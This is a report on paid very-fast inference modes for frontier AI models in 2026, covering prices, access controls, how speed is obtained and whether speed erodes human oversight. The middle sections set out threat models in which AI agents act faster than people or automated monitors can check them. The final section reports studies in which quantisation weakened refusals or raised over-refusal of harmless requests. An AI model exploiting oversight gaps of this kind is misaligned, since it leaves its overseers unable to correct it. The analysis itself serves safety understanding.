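# Very fast inference modes for frontier AI models: capability, oversight and safety in use

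## What fast modes are and who offers them

A fast mode is a paid setting that makes an AI model produce output at several times its usual speed. Companies that began selling fast modes in 2026 include the American AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI and the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, which also builds AI models. Advertised speeds range from 2.5 to 14 times the ordinary speed, and published prices range from two to six times the ordinary price.

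The companies aim these modes at work where someone is waiting for the result, such as a programmer halfway through a change or a customer on the phone. Speed also matters for safety. People review what models write and automated checks screen what models do, but both take time, so a faster model may work faster than they can check it. It may also help reviewers find and fix faults sooner.

### Tokens, speed and waiting time

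Language models read and write text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI charges by the token, with one rate for input tokens (what the customer sends) and a higher one for output tokens (what the model generates). A model generates its output step by step, so a long answer takes longer than a short one. Output speed is the number of tokens per second that one request receives. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs at up to 750 tokens a second, which the company says is up to 14 times its Standard speed. That puts Standard at about 54 tokens, or 40 words, a second, which is already faster than anyone reads. At 750 tokens a second, the model produces roughly a page of print every second.

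Time to first token, the wait between sending a request and receiving the first token of the reply, is separate from output speed. Anthropic's developer guide, *Fast mode*, promises faster output but no particular improvement in time to first token. Users will therefore notice the speedup much more when they ask for a thousand lines of code than when they ask for a one-line answer.

What matters for finished work is end-to-end time, from the request to the completed task. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026), the company estimated it for programming tasks as a sum of four parts:

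end-to-end time = (output tokens ÷ output speed) + (input tokens ÷ reading speed) + time spent running tools + network delay

A fast mode shortens the first part, but the tools take as long as before. Tools account for much of the total time when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task in steps by running code, searching files or sending messages. Ignoring the two smaller terms, a job in which an agent generates 20,000 tokens and spends two minutes running tests takes a little over eight minutes at 54 tokens a second and about two and a half minutes at 750. Generating output 14 times as fast therefore finishes the job only 3.3 times as fast. Any wait for a person's approval would reduce the speedup further.

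Reasoning effort is a setting for how many tokens a model uses to think before it answers or acts. Lower effort also shortens the wait, because the model generates fewer tokens, but it doesn't change the output speed.

People sometimes describe fast modes, imprecisely, as "high-throughput" inference (inference means running a finished model, as opposed to training it). Total throughput is the number of tokens per second that a machine generates for all its users together, and it is usually highest when the machine handles many requests at once, each rather slowly. A fast mode speeds up the buyer's own request but often lowers that total. OpenAI made the same distinction when it launched Codex-Spark on chips from Cerebras, a company that specialises in high-speed inference, saying that ordinary graphics processors still gave "the most cost effective tokens for broad usage". A customer with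 a million documents to process overnight wants total throughput, and pays less for it. In OpenAI's November 2026 price list, *Flagship models*, eligible background requests on the company's newest models cost 30 per cent less than Standard if the customer accepts completion within two hours, and 40 per cent less for completion within eight.

### Same model, smaller model or less thinking

A customer who wants quicker answers can buy the same model at a higher output speed, switch to a smaller, faster model, or keep the same model and lower its reasoning effort. Providers advertise all three in much the same words, though the buyer gets something different from each.

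Anthropic and OpenAI both describe the fast modes they sell as the same models run at higher speed. In the documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic says that fast mode is a different configuration of one model, so "quality and capabilities stay the same". OpenAI presents Ultrafast, its quickest tier, as a way of running GPT-5.6 Sol and later models, with no change of model.

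GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's programming model at the time. OpenAI tuned it for conversation-like work in which a developer interrupts and redirects it. By default it makes small, targeted edits and does not run tests unless the user asks, so part of the time it saves comes from doing less work. OpenAI judged that Spark had no plausible chance of reaching the company's threshold for high capability in cybersecurity or biology, so it poses a different risk from a flagship model in a fast mode. Researchers could learn little about a flagship model in a fast mode by studying Spark's mistakes, or about Spark by studying the flagship's.

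Lowering the reasoning effort keeps the same model but lets it think less. Customers can combine this with a fast mode, and Anthropic suggests doing so for maximum speed on straightforward tasks. Anyone comparing a model's fast and standard modes therefore has to check that both used the same effort setting.

Xiaomi's product is hard to classify as either the same model or a different one. To make it faster, the company stored most of the model's internal numbers at lower precision. *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) reports overall capability "essentially on par with the original", which is a claim about benchmark averages and is weaker than saying the two models are identical.

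### The launches, from February to November 2026

Anthropic was first, releasing a fast version of Claude Opus 4.6, then its frontier model, on 7 February 2026. At launch it cost six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed, with a 50% discount until 16 February (Willison, 2026). OpenAI released Codex-Spark five days after Anthropic's launch. Xiaomi followed in June with a two-week trial that gave priority to businesses and professional developers and limited chat users to 30 minutes a session.

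OpenAI now sells two grades of speed, Fast mode and the faster Ultrafast. Fast mode was called Priority processing until 30 July, when OpenAI renamed it and increased the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol to as much as 2.5 times Standard, according to the developer guide, *Fast mode*. OpenAI previewed Ultrafast on 13 August with a small group of customers. Others could sign up for news through a form, *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, where the company said it would choose customers by "workload fit and availability".

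OpenAI made Ultrafast available to individual subscribers on 29 September, when it introduced a $500-a-month plan. According to Engadget's *OpenAI adds $500(!) Pro subscription, nerfs its existing $200 tier*, Ultrafast generates up to 300 tokens a second in Codex and Work, OpenAI's applications for programming and for longer office projects. It initially used GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model since early that month. Digital Trends' *OpenAI wants $500 a month for ChatGPT now* reported that subscribers on the roughly $20 Plus plan and the $100 and $200 Pro plans had no access at launch. OpenAI later offered Ultrafast on GPT-6.1 Sol, which costs one fifth as much as Astra.

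OpenAI loosened its access rules on 17 November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) covers the wider access and early testers' complaints about unproductive loops and tasks abandoned too soon. Those complaints were about the models, not their speed setting. According to *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*, on the Russian technology site the-geek.ru, the fast mode runs at up to 4.5 times Standard speed and uses up the subscriber's allowance faster. It is available for Sol on the $200 plan and for both models on the $500 plan.

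Prices in the table are in US dollars per million input and output tokens. A dash means the figure is missing from the named sources.

| Date (2026) | Product | Tokens per second | Multiple of standard speed | Price | Access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Claude Opus 4.6 fast mode | – | 2.5 | $30 / $150, six times standard; half price to 16 February | Research preview in Claude Code and for developers; since withdrawn | Willison; Anthropic |
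| 12 February | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark (smaller model) | over 1,000 | – | Within the ChatGPT Pro plan | Research preview for Pro users; a few partner developers | OpenAI |
| 8 June | Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed | over 1,000 | about 10 | Three times standard | By application, 9–23 June | Xiaomi |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | – | up to 2.5 | Twice standard | Developers, request by request | OpenAI |
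| 13 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | up to 14 | – | Selected customers | OpenAI |
| 29 September | GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | up to 300 | – | $60 / $300, six times standard | $500 plan; developers | Engadget; OpenAI |
| By November | GPT-6.1 Sol, Ultrafast | – | – | $12 / $60, six times standard | Organisations with Ultrafast access; eligible plans | OpenAI |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Ultrafast | – | up to 4.5 | Astra $24 / $120, Sol $6 / $30: three times standard, rising to six on 1 March 2027 | Sol on the $200 plan, both on the $500 plan; developers | the-geek.ru; OpenAI |
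| November | Claude fast modes | – | up to 2.5 | Fable 5.2 $16 / $80; Opus 5.5 $8 / $40; Opus 5 $10 / $50 | Claude Code and developers, with conditions | Anthropic |

OpenAI's headline multiple, the speed of Ultrafast relative to Standard, fell from 14 in August to 4.5 in November. The published figures suggest this was mostly because Ultrafast became slower, rather than because Standard became faster. Ultrafast's advertised maximum fell from 750 tokens a second in August to 300 in September. With Standard at its August speed of about 54, a maximum of 300 would give a multiple of 5.6, not far from the November figure. If Ultrafast had stayed at 750, Standard would have had to reach 167 tokens a second, three times its August speed, for the multiple to fall to 4.5. The comparison is rough because the August figure is for GPT-5.6 Sol in a developer preview, while the September figure is for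 GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's own applications. Assuming GPT-6.2 also has a maximum of 300, its Standard speed is about 67, a modest improvement.

Fast-mode prices have fallen more clearly than speeds have risen. A million output tokens in fast mode cost $150 on Claude Opus 4.6 in February and $40 on Opus 5.5 in November, with the same advertised speedup of 2.5 times. On GPT-6.2 Astra, the output tokens for the 20,000-token job in the earlier example cost 80 cents at Standard speed, $1.60 in Fast mode and $2.40 in Ultrafast. The Ultrafast price is due to rise to $4.80 in March 2027, and its multiple of the Standard price will then exceed the advertised speed multiple.

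Switching speed partway through a job can cost extra. Companies store, or cache, text that a model has already read and charge less when the model uses it again, but Anthropic keeps separate caches for its two speeds. A user who turns on fast mode late in a conversation therefore pays the full fast price for everything said so far. On Fable 5.2, carrying over a conversation of 500,000 tokens would cost $8, not including the model's reply.

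### Who may switch them on

An individual Claude Code subscriber turns fast mode on with a typed command, and Anthropic bills its use separately from the subscription. On Team and Enterprise plans, fast mode is off by default, and an Owner, the plan's top administrator, has to enable it before anyone else can use it. After that, a user's choice generally carries over between sessions. An organisation can instead start every session at standard speed, which Anthropic recommends for controlling costs when people run several sessions at once. It can also block fast mode or leave the relevant models off its list of permitted models.

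The rules for developers who build their own software on Claude vary by model. Customers on Anthropic's Start, Build and Scale usage tiers can use fast mode on Opus 5.5 without requesting access, while Opus 5 requires an account manager or a place on a waiting list. Anthropic's developer guide does not list Fable 5.2, although the Claude Code documentation does. The line-up also changes quickly. Anthropic withdrew fast mode from Opus 4.7 on 24 July, a month after announcing the change, and scheduled its removal from Opus 4.8 for 30 November.

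OpenAI lets developers request Fast mode for individual requests or make it the default for a whole project. With the project default on, any request that does not name a tier uses Fast mode, so a programmer may be using it without having chosen it. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* describes Ultrafast as a separate tier, open to organisations that have access and, in Work and Codex, to eligible plans. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* states that the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, are off by default in the desktop preview of Work and Codex. Their Ultrafast mode is therefore also unavailable there until a workspace owner enables the models for everyone or for chosen roles.

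Turning on fast mode does not guarantee fast responses. When a Claude Code user reaches the limit for fast requests, the tool drops to standard speed and price, then returns to fast mode after a pause. OpenAI may move some Fast requests to Standard when a customer's traffic grows too quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI both label each response with the tier that produced it, and anyone who later wants to know how fast an agent was running needs those labels. OpenAI warns that a project's current setting does not show which tier served an earlier request.

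### What the companies recommend them for

Anthropic recommends fast mode for quick rounds of code changes, live debugging and work with tight deadlines. It advises standard speed for long autonomous tasks, batch jobs and the automated pipelines that test and release software, because the premium pays for shorter waits and nobody is waiting in those cases. OpenAI similarly suggests Fast mode for "user-facing applications with regular traffic" and warns against using it for bulk data processing, which seldom needs the speed and can trigger the drop to Standard.

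OpenAI's August announcement proposed five uses for Ultrafast: financial research and security, customer support and voice calls, online shopping, live research and experimentation, and responding to failures in computer systems. OpenAI said that fast service had until then usually meant a smaller or more specialised model, so businesses had to choose between speed and quality. Xiaomi went further, naming trading signals, fraud blocking and assistance during surgery.

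These recommendations are mostly based on the assumption that a person is close to the work. OpenAI says of its own use during system failures that "engineers remain responsible for judgment and deployment", and all of Anthropic's examples involve someone at a keyboard or facing a deadline. The products do not require this. Claude Code accepts fast mode in sessions that run without a user present, if the person who starts them includes the setting, and Anthropic's service for hosted agents accepts the same option. A company can therefore run a fast agent overnight with nobody watching, although fast mode costs extra and Anthropic advises against using it for such work.

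## Three views of what faster models change

People who write about fast AI disagree over what the speed changes. The companies that sell it describe it as a simple improvement that gives users the same intelligence sooner. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI argue that people can't supervise a system they can't follow, even if its output is good. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think output speed matters less than it seems, because tools, organisations and human review set the pace of most work.

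Only the companies are writing about fast modes. The researchers discuss machine speed in general, sometimes millions of times human speed, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply to a fast mode.

### The same intelligence, sooner

When OpenAI previewed Ultrafast, it wrote that once speed no longer requires giving up intelligence, "AI can move into the most time-sensitive ...". Its main example from inside the company is an outage, when engineers have to work out what went wrong while the system and the evidence are still changing. Ultrafast reads the logs and the staff's messages, suggests what to check next and helps prepare a fix, so engineers take less time to notice a signal, test a guess and choose what to do. OpenAI's researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. The company expects Ultrafast to let them repeat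 this cycle several times in a working day.

Cerebras makes the chips behind Ultrafast, and its post *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) argues that fast agents make it unnecessary to switch between several tasks. People who use slow agents often start several at once and move between them while they wait. Er quotes an OpenAI researcher, Jeffrey Wang, whose tasks now finish "before I even have the opportunity to context-switch". Er also expects security teams to detect intruders sooner and contain the losses.

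Xiaomi makes the strongest claim, that "speed itself begins to transmute into intelligence". It says a fast model can try dozens of lines of reasoning, check them and correct itself in the time a slow one needs for one answer. If that works, a fast mode gives buyers better answers as well as quicker ones.

The safety argument is that fast modes make AI safer to use because they save time without changing the quality of each output. On this view, people check a result better while the problem is still fresh than when they return to it after three other jobs. Quicker diagnosis also limits the damage from an outage or a break-in, which grows with time. The companies state that quality holds and that responders gain time, but the claim about better checking is an inference from what they say. Er and Wang are writing about productivity, and a person who stays with a task can still approve the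 result without reading it.

OpenAI and Xiaomi charge extra for speed, and Cerebras sells the hardware, so all three companies profit from it. That doesn't make them wrong, but the evidence for their case is mostly their own. In one of Cerebras's own tests, Ultrafast answered 2,500 exam questions seven times faster than Claude Fable 5, with comparable accuracy. Because that test compared two different models, it can't show whether the speed setting changed anything. A better test compared GPT-5.6 Sol at standard speed and on Ultrafast on office tasks, and Er reports no loss of quality. OpenAI gives no figures for how much sooner its outages ended.

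The sellers also describe uses that fit poorly with the picture of an engaged user. Andy Hock, Cerebras's strategy chief, said in an interview that one question to an agent system spawns "a family of daughter agents that are all doing different work", and that speed makes the difference there. The interview appears in Anthony (2026), in *Agentic workflows make speed a requirement, says Cerebras*. A user might follow the question and the answer closely and see almost nothing of what the family did in between. Xiaomi wants its model inside "real-time decision loops" that respond within milliseconds, where nobody could take part at all. (At 1,000 tokens a second, a millisecond is long enough for one token, so there wouldn't be much thinking in the loop either.)

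### Too fast to follow

The best-known description of a mind too fast for people to keep up with comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). One kind of superintelligence he describes is a speed superintelligence, which could do what a human does, but faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, notes that the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. Bostrom gives the example of a mind running at 10,000 times human speed while a friend drops a teacup. In the passage, as quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), the cup sinks towards the carpet over several hours, which leaves time to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap. A one-metre fall actually takes a little under half a second, so it would seem to last about 75 minutes.

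Bostrom was writing about whole brain emulations, detailed copies of human brains running on fast hardware. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, makes the same contrast for AI in general. He had found that when he told people one story of AI going wrong, they thought of a way to prevent it and stopped worrying. His *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* recommends showing them a video in which people barely move. They are then asked to imagine AI systems all over the world deciding and acting 10 million times faster than humans, who would look "nearly-stationary" and "plant-like" to those systems. The figure comes from how much faster transistors switch than brain cells fire. Critch had tried the comparison on about 30 people, half of them with the video, and thought it made them more thoughtful. That is some evidence that the comparison persuades people, but not that it is accurate.

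At more modest speeds, the argument looks like this:

1. To prevent a harm, someone has to notice what a system is doing, understand it and step in before the harm happens.
2. People need a certain amount of time for this, and they can't shorten it much.
3. A faster system does more in that time.
4. So people have less control over a faster system, even if each of its outputs is exactly as good as before.

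Readers of Critch's post raised two main objections. Several doubted the figure of 10 million, though one thought that 100 times was plausible and that the argument mostly held at that speed. Others pointed out that faster thinking doesn't bring equally fast action. A military drone taken over by an AI would fly no faster than before, and moving it 100 times faster would take at least 10,000 times the energy. An AI that needs people to do things for it also has to wait for them. Another reader found this last point more worrying than reassuring, because AI systems that can bypass people, and people who hand more of their decisions to AI, would have an advantage over everyone who waits.

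The objection about physical action is weaker for the agents that fast modes speed up, because they work on files, servers and messages. Ultrafast has also passed the hundredfold speed-up that Critch's reader thought plausible, though only for producing text and not for finishing tasks. A good typist writes about 80 words a minute. A model writes about 30 times as fast at the Standard speed implied by OpenAI's August figures, and more than 400 times as fast at 750 tokens a second.

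Even at Standard speed, a model generates text faster than anyone can read it. A fast mode increases how much an agent can do between a supervisor's checks. If the checks are ten minutes apart, the agent can generate up to 32,000 tokens between them at Standard speed and up to 450,000 at 750 tokens a second. Time spent running tools lowers both figures.

In February 2026 the software developer Armin Ronacher wrote that teams using AI agents were excited by how quickly they could now deliver software, but confused about "how to keep up with the pace they themselves created". He compared their projects to a Starbucks swamped by mobile orders, where nobody can tell how long the queue is. Some proposed code changes go out of date before anyone can review and accept them. Ronacher was describing the volume of AI-written code, which also grows when more people use agents at ordinary speed.

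Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that researchers haven't solved alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want) and monitoring well enough for companies to keep developing new models at full speed, according to Aaj Tak's *AI CEOs का पब्लिसिटी स्टंट या सच में 10 साल में खत्म*, a Hindi news report from September 2026. His warning applies only indirectly to fast modes. If monitoring isn't good enough for today's agents, running them faster won't improve it.

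### Other things set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers around it. They argue that AI likewise changes little until companies build products with it and people change how they work, and that each of those stages has its own speed limit.

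The essay also argues that computers beat people at chess because people are slow, but that "speed limitations are irrelevant in most areas" because most work needs neither rapid calculation nor quick reactions. For the few tasks that need speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automated tools to handle the fast part while people keep control of the whole system.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that AI seldom speeds up a job's bottleneck. Earlier software has already sped up much of what was easy to speed up, and regulation and other outside constraints keep the remaining bottlenecks in place.

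A simple calculation shows how strong this argument can be. If a colleague spends half an hour reviewing the result of the 20,000-token job described earlier, the whole job takes 38 minutes at 54 tokens a second and 32 minutes at 750. Generating output nearly 14 times as fast therefore shortens the whole job by 15 per cent.

Engineers are trying to remove some of these delays. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, told a conference in 2026 that programmers hardly notice the startup time of a compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, but that such waits hold up agents that work much faster than people. Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* reports that he and Nvidia's chief scientist want to redesign software tools for agents. Agents may therefore spend less time waiting for tools.

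Narayanan wants to keep the delay that comes from people. Commenting on a chart Anthropic published of how far it has automated its own research, he predicted that AI would take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving humans with the work in between, which is hard to write down but still essential. The resulting bottleneck, he wrote, "is a good thing and is essential for remaining in control". He doesn't think people have to approve every task, as long as the process has enough points where someone can check it. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a person has to approve every action, either the reviewer turns into "a rubber stamp" or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer monitoring that calls a person in when something looks wrong, circuit breakers that stop a system automatically, tight limits on what it can access, and actions that people can undo.

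Applied to fast modes, their reasoning implies that faster output shortens only part of most work, so the overall pace changes little and people keep enough time to stay in charge.

The conclusion about control follows only if organisations keep the slow steps, such as review. In the example above, review takes up 79 per cent of the job at Standard speed and 92 per cent at 750 tokens a second. The fast mode saves six minutes, and skipping the review would save another thirty. A team that has paid extra for speed will notice that review now accounts for nearly all of the wait, and this is the pressure that Critch's reader was worried about.

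Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces, backed by regulation, to discourage badly controlled AI, because it makes too many mistakes to be good business. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber, which took more risks. But a crash is much easier to see than a skipped code review, so customers may not punish careless software teams in the same way.

Their reactor example also fits fast modes poorly. A reactor controller is safe to leave unsupervised because it does one narrow job. OpenAI and Xiaomi are offering fast models for outages, fraud and trading, where reaction time does matter, but these are general-purpose models that can do many things their owners didn't plan for.

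Narayanan and Kapoor have made two concessions of their own. They accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They rely on better defences and quicker recovery to deal with misuse. The second concession is an exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a closed loop. They admitted in 2025 that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. Narayanan's 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, still treats it as a break that could overturn their framework.

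### The questions that divide them

A reader can accept part of one of these positions without accepting all of it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a reader can accept their argument about the economy and reject the one about safety. Most of the disagreement over fast modes is about five questions.

1. Is it the same model? The companies' case depends on this, but the worry about control remains even if the model is identical.

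2. Does speed add capability? Xiaomi says it does, because a fast model can make more attempts in the same time. If so, it may also be better at harmful tasks, and safety tests that allow a fixed time at standard speed could underrate it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect large gains only in the few areas that resemble chess.

3. Can people keep up? Wang finds it easier to stay with his work when the agent is fast, while Ronacher saw whole teams fall behind. Both could be right, since Wang was following his own tasks and Ronacher's reviewers were receiving the output of everyone else's agents.

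4. Can automated checks keep up? If people can't read everything, software has to do some of the checking. A blocking check has to finish before the agent may act, so it uses up part of the time the customer paid to save. An after-the-fact check runs while the agent carries on and can only stop what comes next, and a faster agent gets further before it does. The monitoring and circuit breakers that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend face the same choice.

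5. Who gains in an emergency? What matters here is containment time, from the start of a harmful event until someone stops it. OpenAI and Cerebras expect defenders to shorten it, but attackers can use fast models too. A company whose engineers need approval before they change a live system will get less out of the same speed than an intruder who asks nobody.

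## How the speed is obtained, and whether the model stays the same

Anthropic describes its fast mode as "the same model with a faster inference configuration" but doesn't disclose the configuration. Engineers know only a handful of ways to make a model generate text faster, and most of them, in theory, leave the output unchanged. Storing the model's numbers less precisely changes the output slightly, and switching to a smaller model can change it a lot.

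### Why one request can go only so fast

A language model generates text one token at a time, because each new token depends on all the tokens before it. Fifty tokens normally take fifty runs of the model. During each run, the chip has to fetch the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, also called parameters) from memory. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) explains that large models are often limited by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes that memory can deliver each second, rather than by arithmetic. The chip therefore spends much of its time waiting for data.

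If a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token (its "active" parameters) and each takes up one byte, the chip must read 100 gigabytes per token. Many large models have more parameters in total but use only some of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Memory that delivers 8 terabytes a second can supply 100 gigabytes 80 times a second, so one request gets at most 80 tokens a second. A chip with twice the arithmetic power but the same memory would be no faster.

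When reading a prompt, unlike when generating text, the model has all the input tokens from the start, so it can process them together and use each weight many times once the chip has fetched it. Relieving the memory limit therefore speeds up generation much more than reading, which is probably why Anthropic promises no particular improvement in time to first token.

### Sharing each read among many users

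Providers usually group requests from several users into a batch, so the chip can fetch each weight once and apply it to every request. Each request still adds some work, because the chip must also read a stored record of that user's conversation.

Suppose this record takes up 1 gigabyte per user and all users share the same 100 gigabytes of weights. With 100 users in the batch, the chip reads 200 gigabytes per step. Each user gets 40 tokens a second, and the chip produces 4,000 in total. If the provider cuts the batch to 20 users, the chip reads 120 gigabytes per step, each user gets 67 tokens a second, and the chip produces 1,333 in total. Each user's output is two thirds faster, but each token costs three times as much to produce because the chip produces a third as many.

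A user who had the machine to themselves would get 79 tokens a second at 50 times the cost per token. Smaller batches increase speed somewhat more in a mixture-of-experts model, because different users' tokens need different parts of the model and the machine has to fetch most of those parts for a large batch.

This is the main reason faster service costs more per token. In this example, smaller batches can bring a user close to 80 tokens a second but never beyond it. To reach several hundred, a provider has to read the weights faster, read them less often, or read fewer bytes each time.

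### More chips, and memory on the chip

A provider can read the weights faster by splitting each layer over several chips. If eight chips each hold an eighth of the example model, they read their shares at the same time, and the limit rises from 80 tokens a second to 640. The chips must combine their partial results at every layer before any of them can continue, so the real gain is smaller and shrinks as the provider adds chips. The customer also pays to use eight chips.

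Cerebras keeps the weights on the processor itself. An ordinary graphics processor holds most of a large model in separate memory chips and fetches the weights again for each step. Cerebras makes one chip from a whole silicon wafer, with hundreds of thousands of processing cores, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras chips*. Er writes that each wafer has 44 gigabytes of very fast memory on it. The layers of a large model are spread across a row of wafers, and each token passes from one wafer to the next.

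The drawback is that each wafer holds only 44 gigabytes. The 100-gigabyte example would need three wafers, and a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would need 23. Using a mixture-of-experts model doesn't reduce the number, because all its parameters have to be on the wafers even if each token needs only a few of them. The number of wafers therefore grows with the model, although Er's claim that the design "scales smoothly with model size" may be true of speed. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI has signed a deal to bring 750 megawatts of Cerebras-backed computing into service in stages through 2028.

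### Drafting tokens ahead

Speculative decoding produces several tokens for each read of the weights. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one run. This is possible because the proposed tokens, like those in a prompt, are all available at once.

For each proposed token, let q be the probability that the draft model gave it and p the probability that the large model gives it. Leviathan and colleagues accept or reject it by this rule:

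1. If q is no greater than p, keep the token.
2. If q is greater than p, keep it with probability p/q.
3. At the first rejection, discard the rest of the draft and choose a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the draft model did, in proportion to the difference.
4. If the large model accepts the whole draft, take one more token from the large model.

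The output has exactly the same probabilities as the large model's. Suppose the next token can only be "yes" or "no". The large model gives "yes" a probability of 60 per cent and "no" 40 per cent, while the draft model gives "yes" 80 per cent and "no" 20 per cent. The draft model therefore proposes "yes" 80 per cent of the time, and the rule keeps three quarters of those proposals (0.6/0.8), so the output is "yes" 60 per cent of the time. The rule changes the rejected proposals, which are 20 per cent of all cases, to "no". It also keeps every "no" the draft model proposes, which is another 20 per cent, so the output is "no" 40 per cent of the time.

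The same calculation works for any number of tokens. An accepted draft produces each token with a probability equal to the smaller of p and q, and the replacement step adds the probability needed to bring the total to p.

In the example, the large model accepts the draft's proposal 80 per cent of the time. If a is this acceptance rate and k is the number of tokens in each draft, and each acceptance is independent of the others, then

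expected tokens per run of the large model = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and k = 4, this gives an average of 3.36 tokens per run. Every run yields at least one token, and the chances of a second, third, fourth and fifth are 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41. The average is the sum 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41.

Drafting also takes time. If one run of the draft model takes 5 per cent as long as a run of the large one, four draft runs lengthen each cycle by a fifth, and the speedup falls to 2.8. Leviathan and colleagues measured speedups of two to three times on T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. The large model checks five positions to produce 3.36 tokens, so it does about 50 per cent more arithmetic per token. This adds little time when the chip is waiting for memory, but a chip with a large batch may have no spare capacity for it.

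A poor draft model slows the system but does not make its output worse. Even a draft model with no safety training would not make the output less safe, because the rule would reject its suggestions often enough to restore the large model's probabilities. The guarantee covers only probabilities, so two runs can still produce different text, as they can without a draft model. The guarantee no longer holds if a provider loosens the rule to gain more speed and accepts suggestions that the strict rule would narrowly reject.

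Xiaomi uses a variant called DFlash in UltraSpeed. DFlash's draft model fills in a whole block of tokens at once instead of one after another, which removes most of the extra time needed for longer drafts.

### Fewer bytes and smaller models

Providers can also store each weight in fewer bits, which is called quantisation. At four bits per weight instead of eight, the example model shrinks to 50 gigabytes and its limit doubles to 160 tokens a second. But four bits can represent only 16 different values, so nearly every weight changes slightly and the resulting model approximates the original.

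Xiaomi found that storing the whole model in four bits damaged complex reasoning, logic and code generation. It therefore used four bits only for the "experts", the interchangeable parts of a mixture-of-experts model, which hold most of the weights and are least affected by rounding. It also trained the model further with the rounding in place so that the model could adapt. Xiaomi combines this with DFlash and custom software to run a trillion-parameter model at over 1,000 tokens a second on one machine with eight ordinary graphics processors.

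The most direct way to cut the bytes read per token is to switch to a smaller model. A model with 10 billion active parameters would have a limit of 800 tokens a second on the example hardware. It would also be a different model, as GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark is.

| Method | How it helps | In the example | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller batches | Fewer users share each step | 40 to 67 tokens a second, from 100 users to 20 | Same, apart from rounding |
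| More chips | Chips read the weights in parallel | Limit of 640 with eight chips | Same, apart from rounding |
| On-chip memory | Weights stay on the processor | – | Same, apart from rounding |
| Speculative decoding | Several tokens per read | About 2.8 times faster | Same probabilities under the strict rule |
| Lower precision | Fewer bytes per weight | Limit of 160 at four bits | Approximately the same |
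| Smaller model | Fewer weights | Limit of 800 with 10 billion parameters | A different model |

The rounding in the first three rows is much finer than the rounding of weights. Computers round after each step of arithmetic, and a different batch size or chip can change the order of the steps, and so the rounded result. Occasionally this changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the reply then differs too.

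A provider can combine several of these methods, as Xiaomi does. Smaller batches, more chips or speculative decoding could produce Anthropic's 2.5-fold speedup without changing the weights, so the company's claim is technically plausible. Lower precision could also produce this speedup, so the speedup doesn't confirm the claim.

### What lower precision does to refusals

Companies usually test compressed models on capability benchmarks. Two studies from 2026 suggest that these benchmarks can miss changes in safety behaviour, particularly in whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

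*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six small models, stored at various levels of precision. In nine of the compressed versions, the quality score held steady or rose while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 versions compressed with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular four-bit methods. In the worst case, a GPTQ version of Meta's very small Llama 3.2 1B, the refusal rate fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by 8.

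Compression is very unlikely to have improved that model, so the rise probably reflects the way the score works, which is by measuring how closely a reply resembles a reference text. Companies that sell frontier models use harder benchmarks. A second AI judge relabelled 11,470 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90 per cent. All the dangerous cases still counted as dangerous under its labels. Kadadekar found no such cases at five bits or more, where refusal rates changed by less than 3 percentage points.

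Quantization can also make a model refuse more often. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested four-bit copies of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45 per cent of the jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get round a model's refusals), while its four-bit copy complied with 35 per cent. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so its lower compliance did not reflect better judgment.

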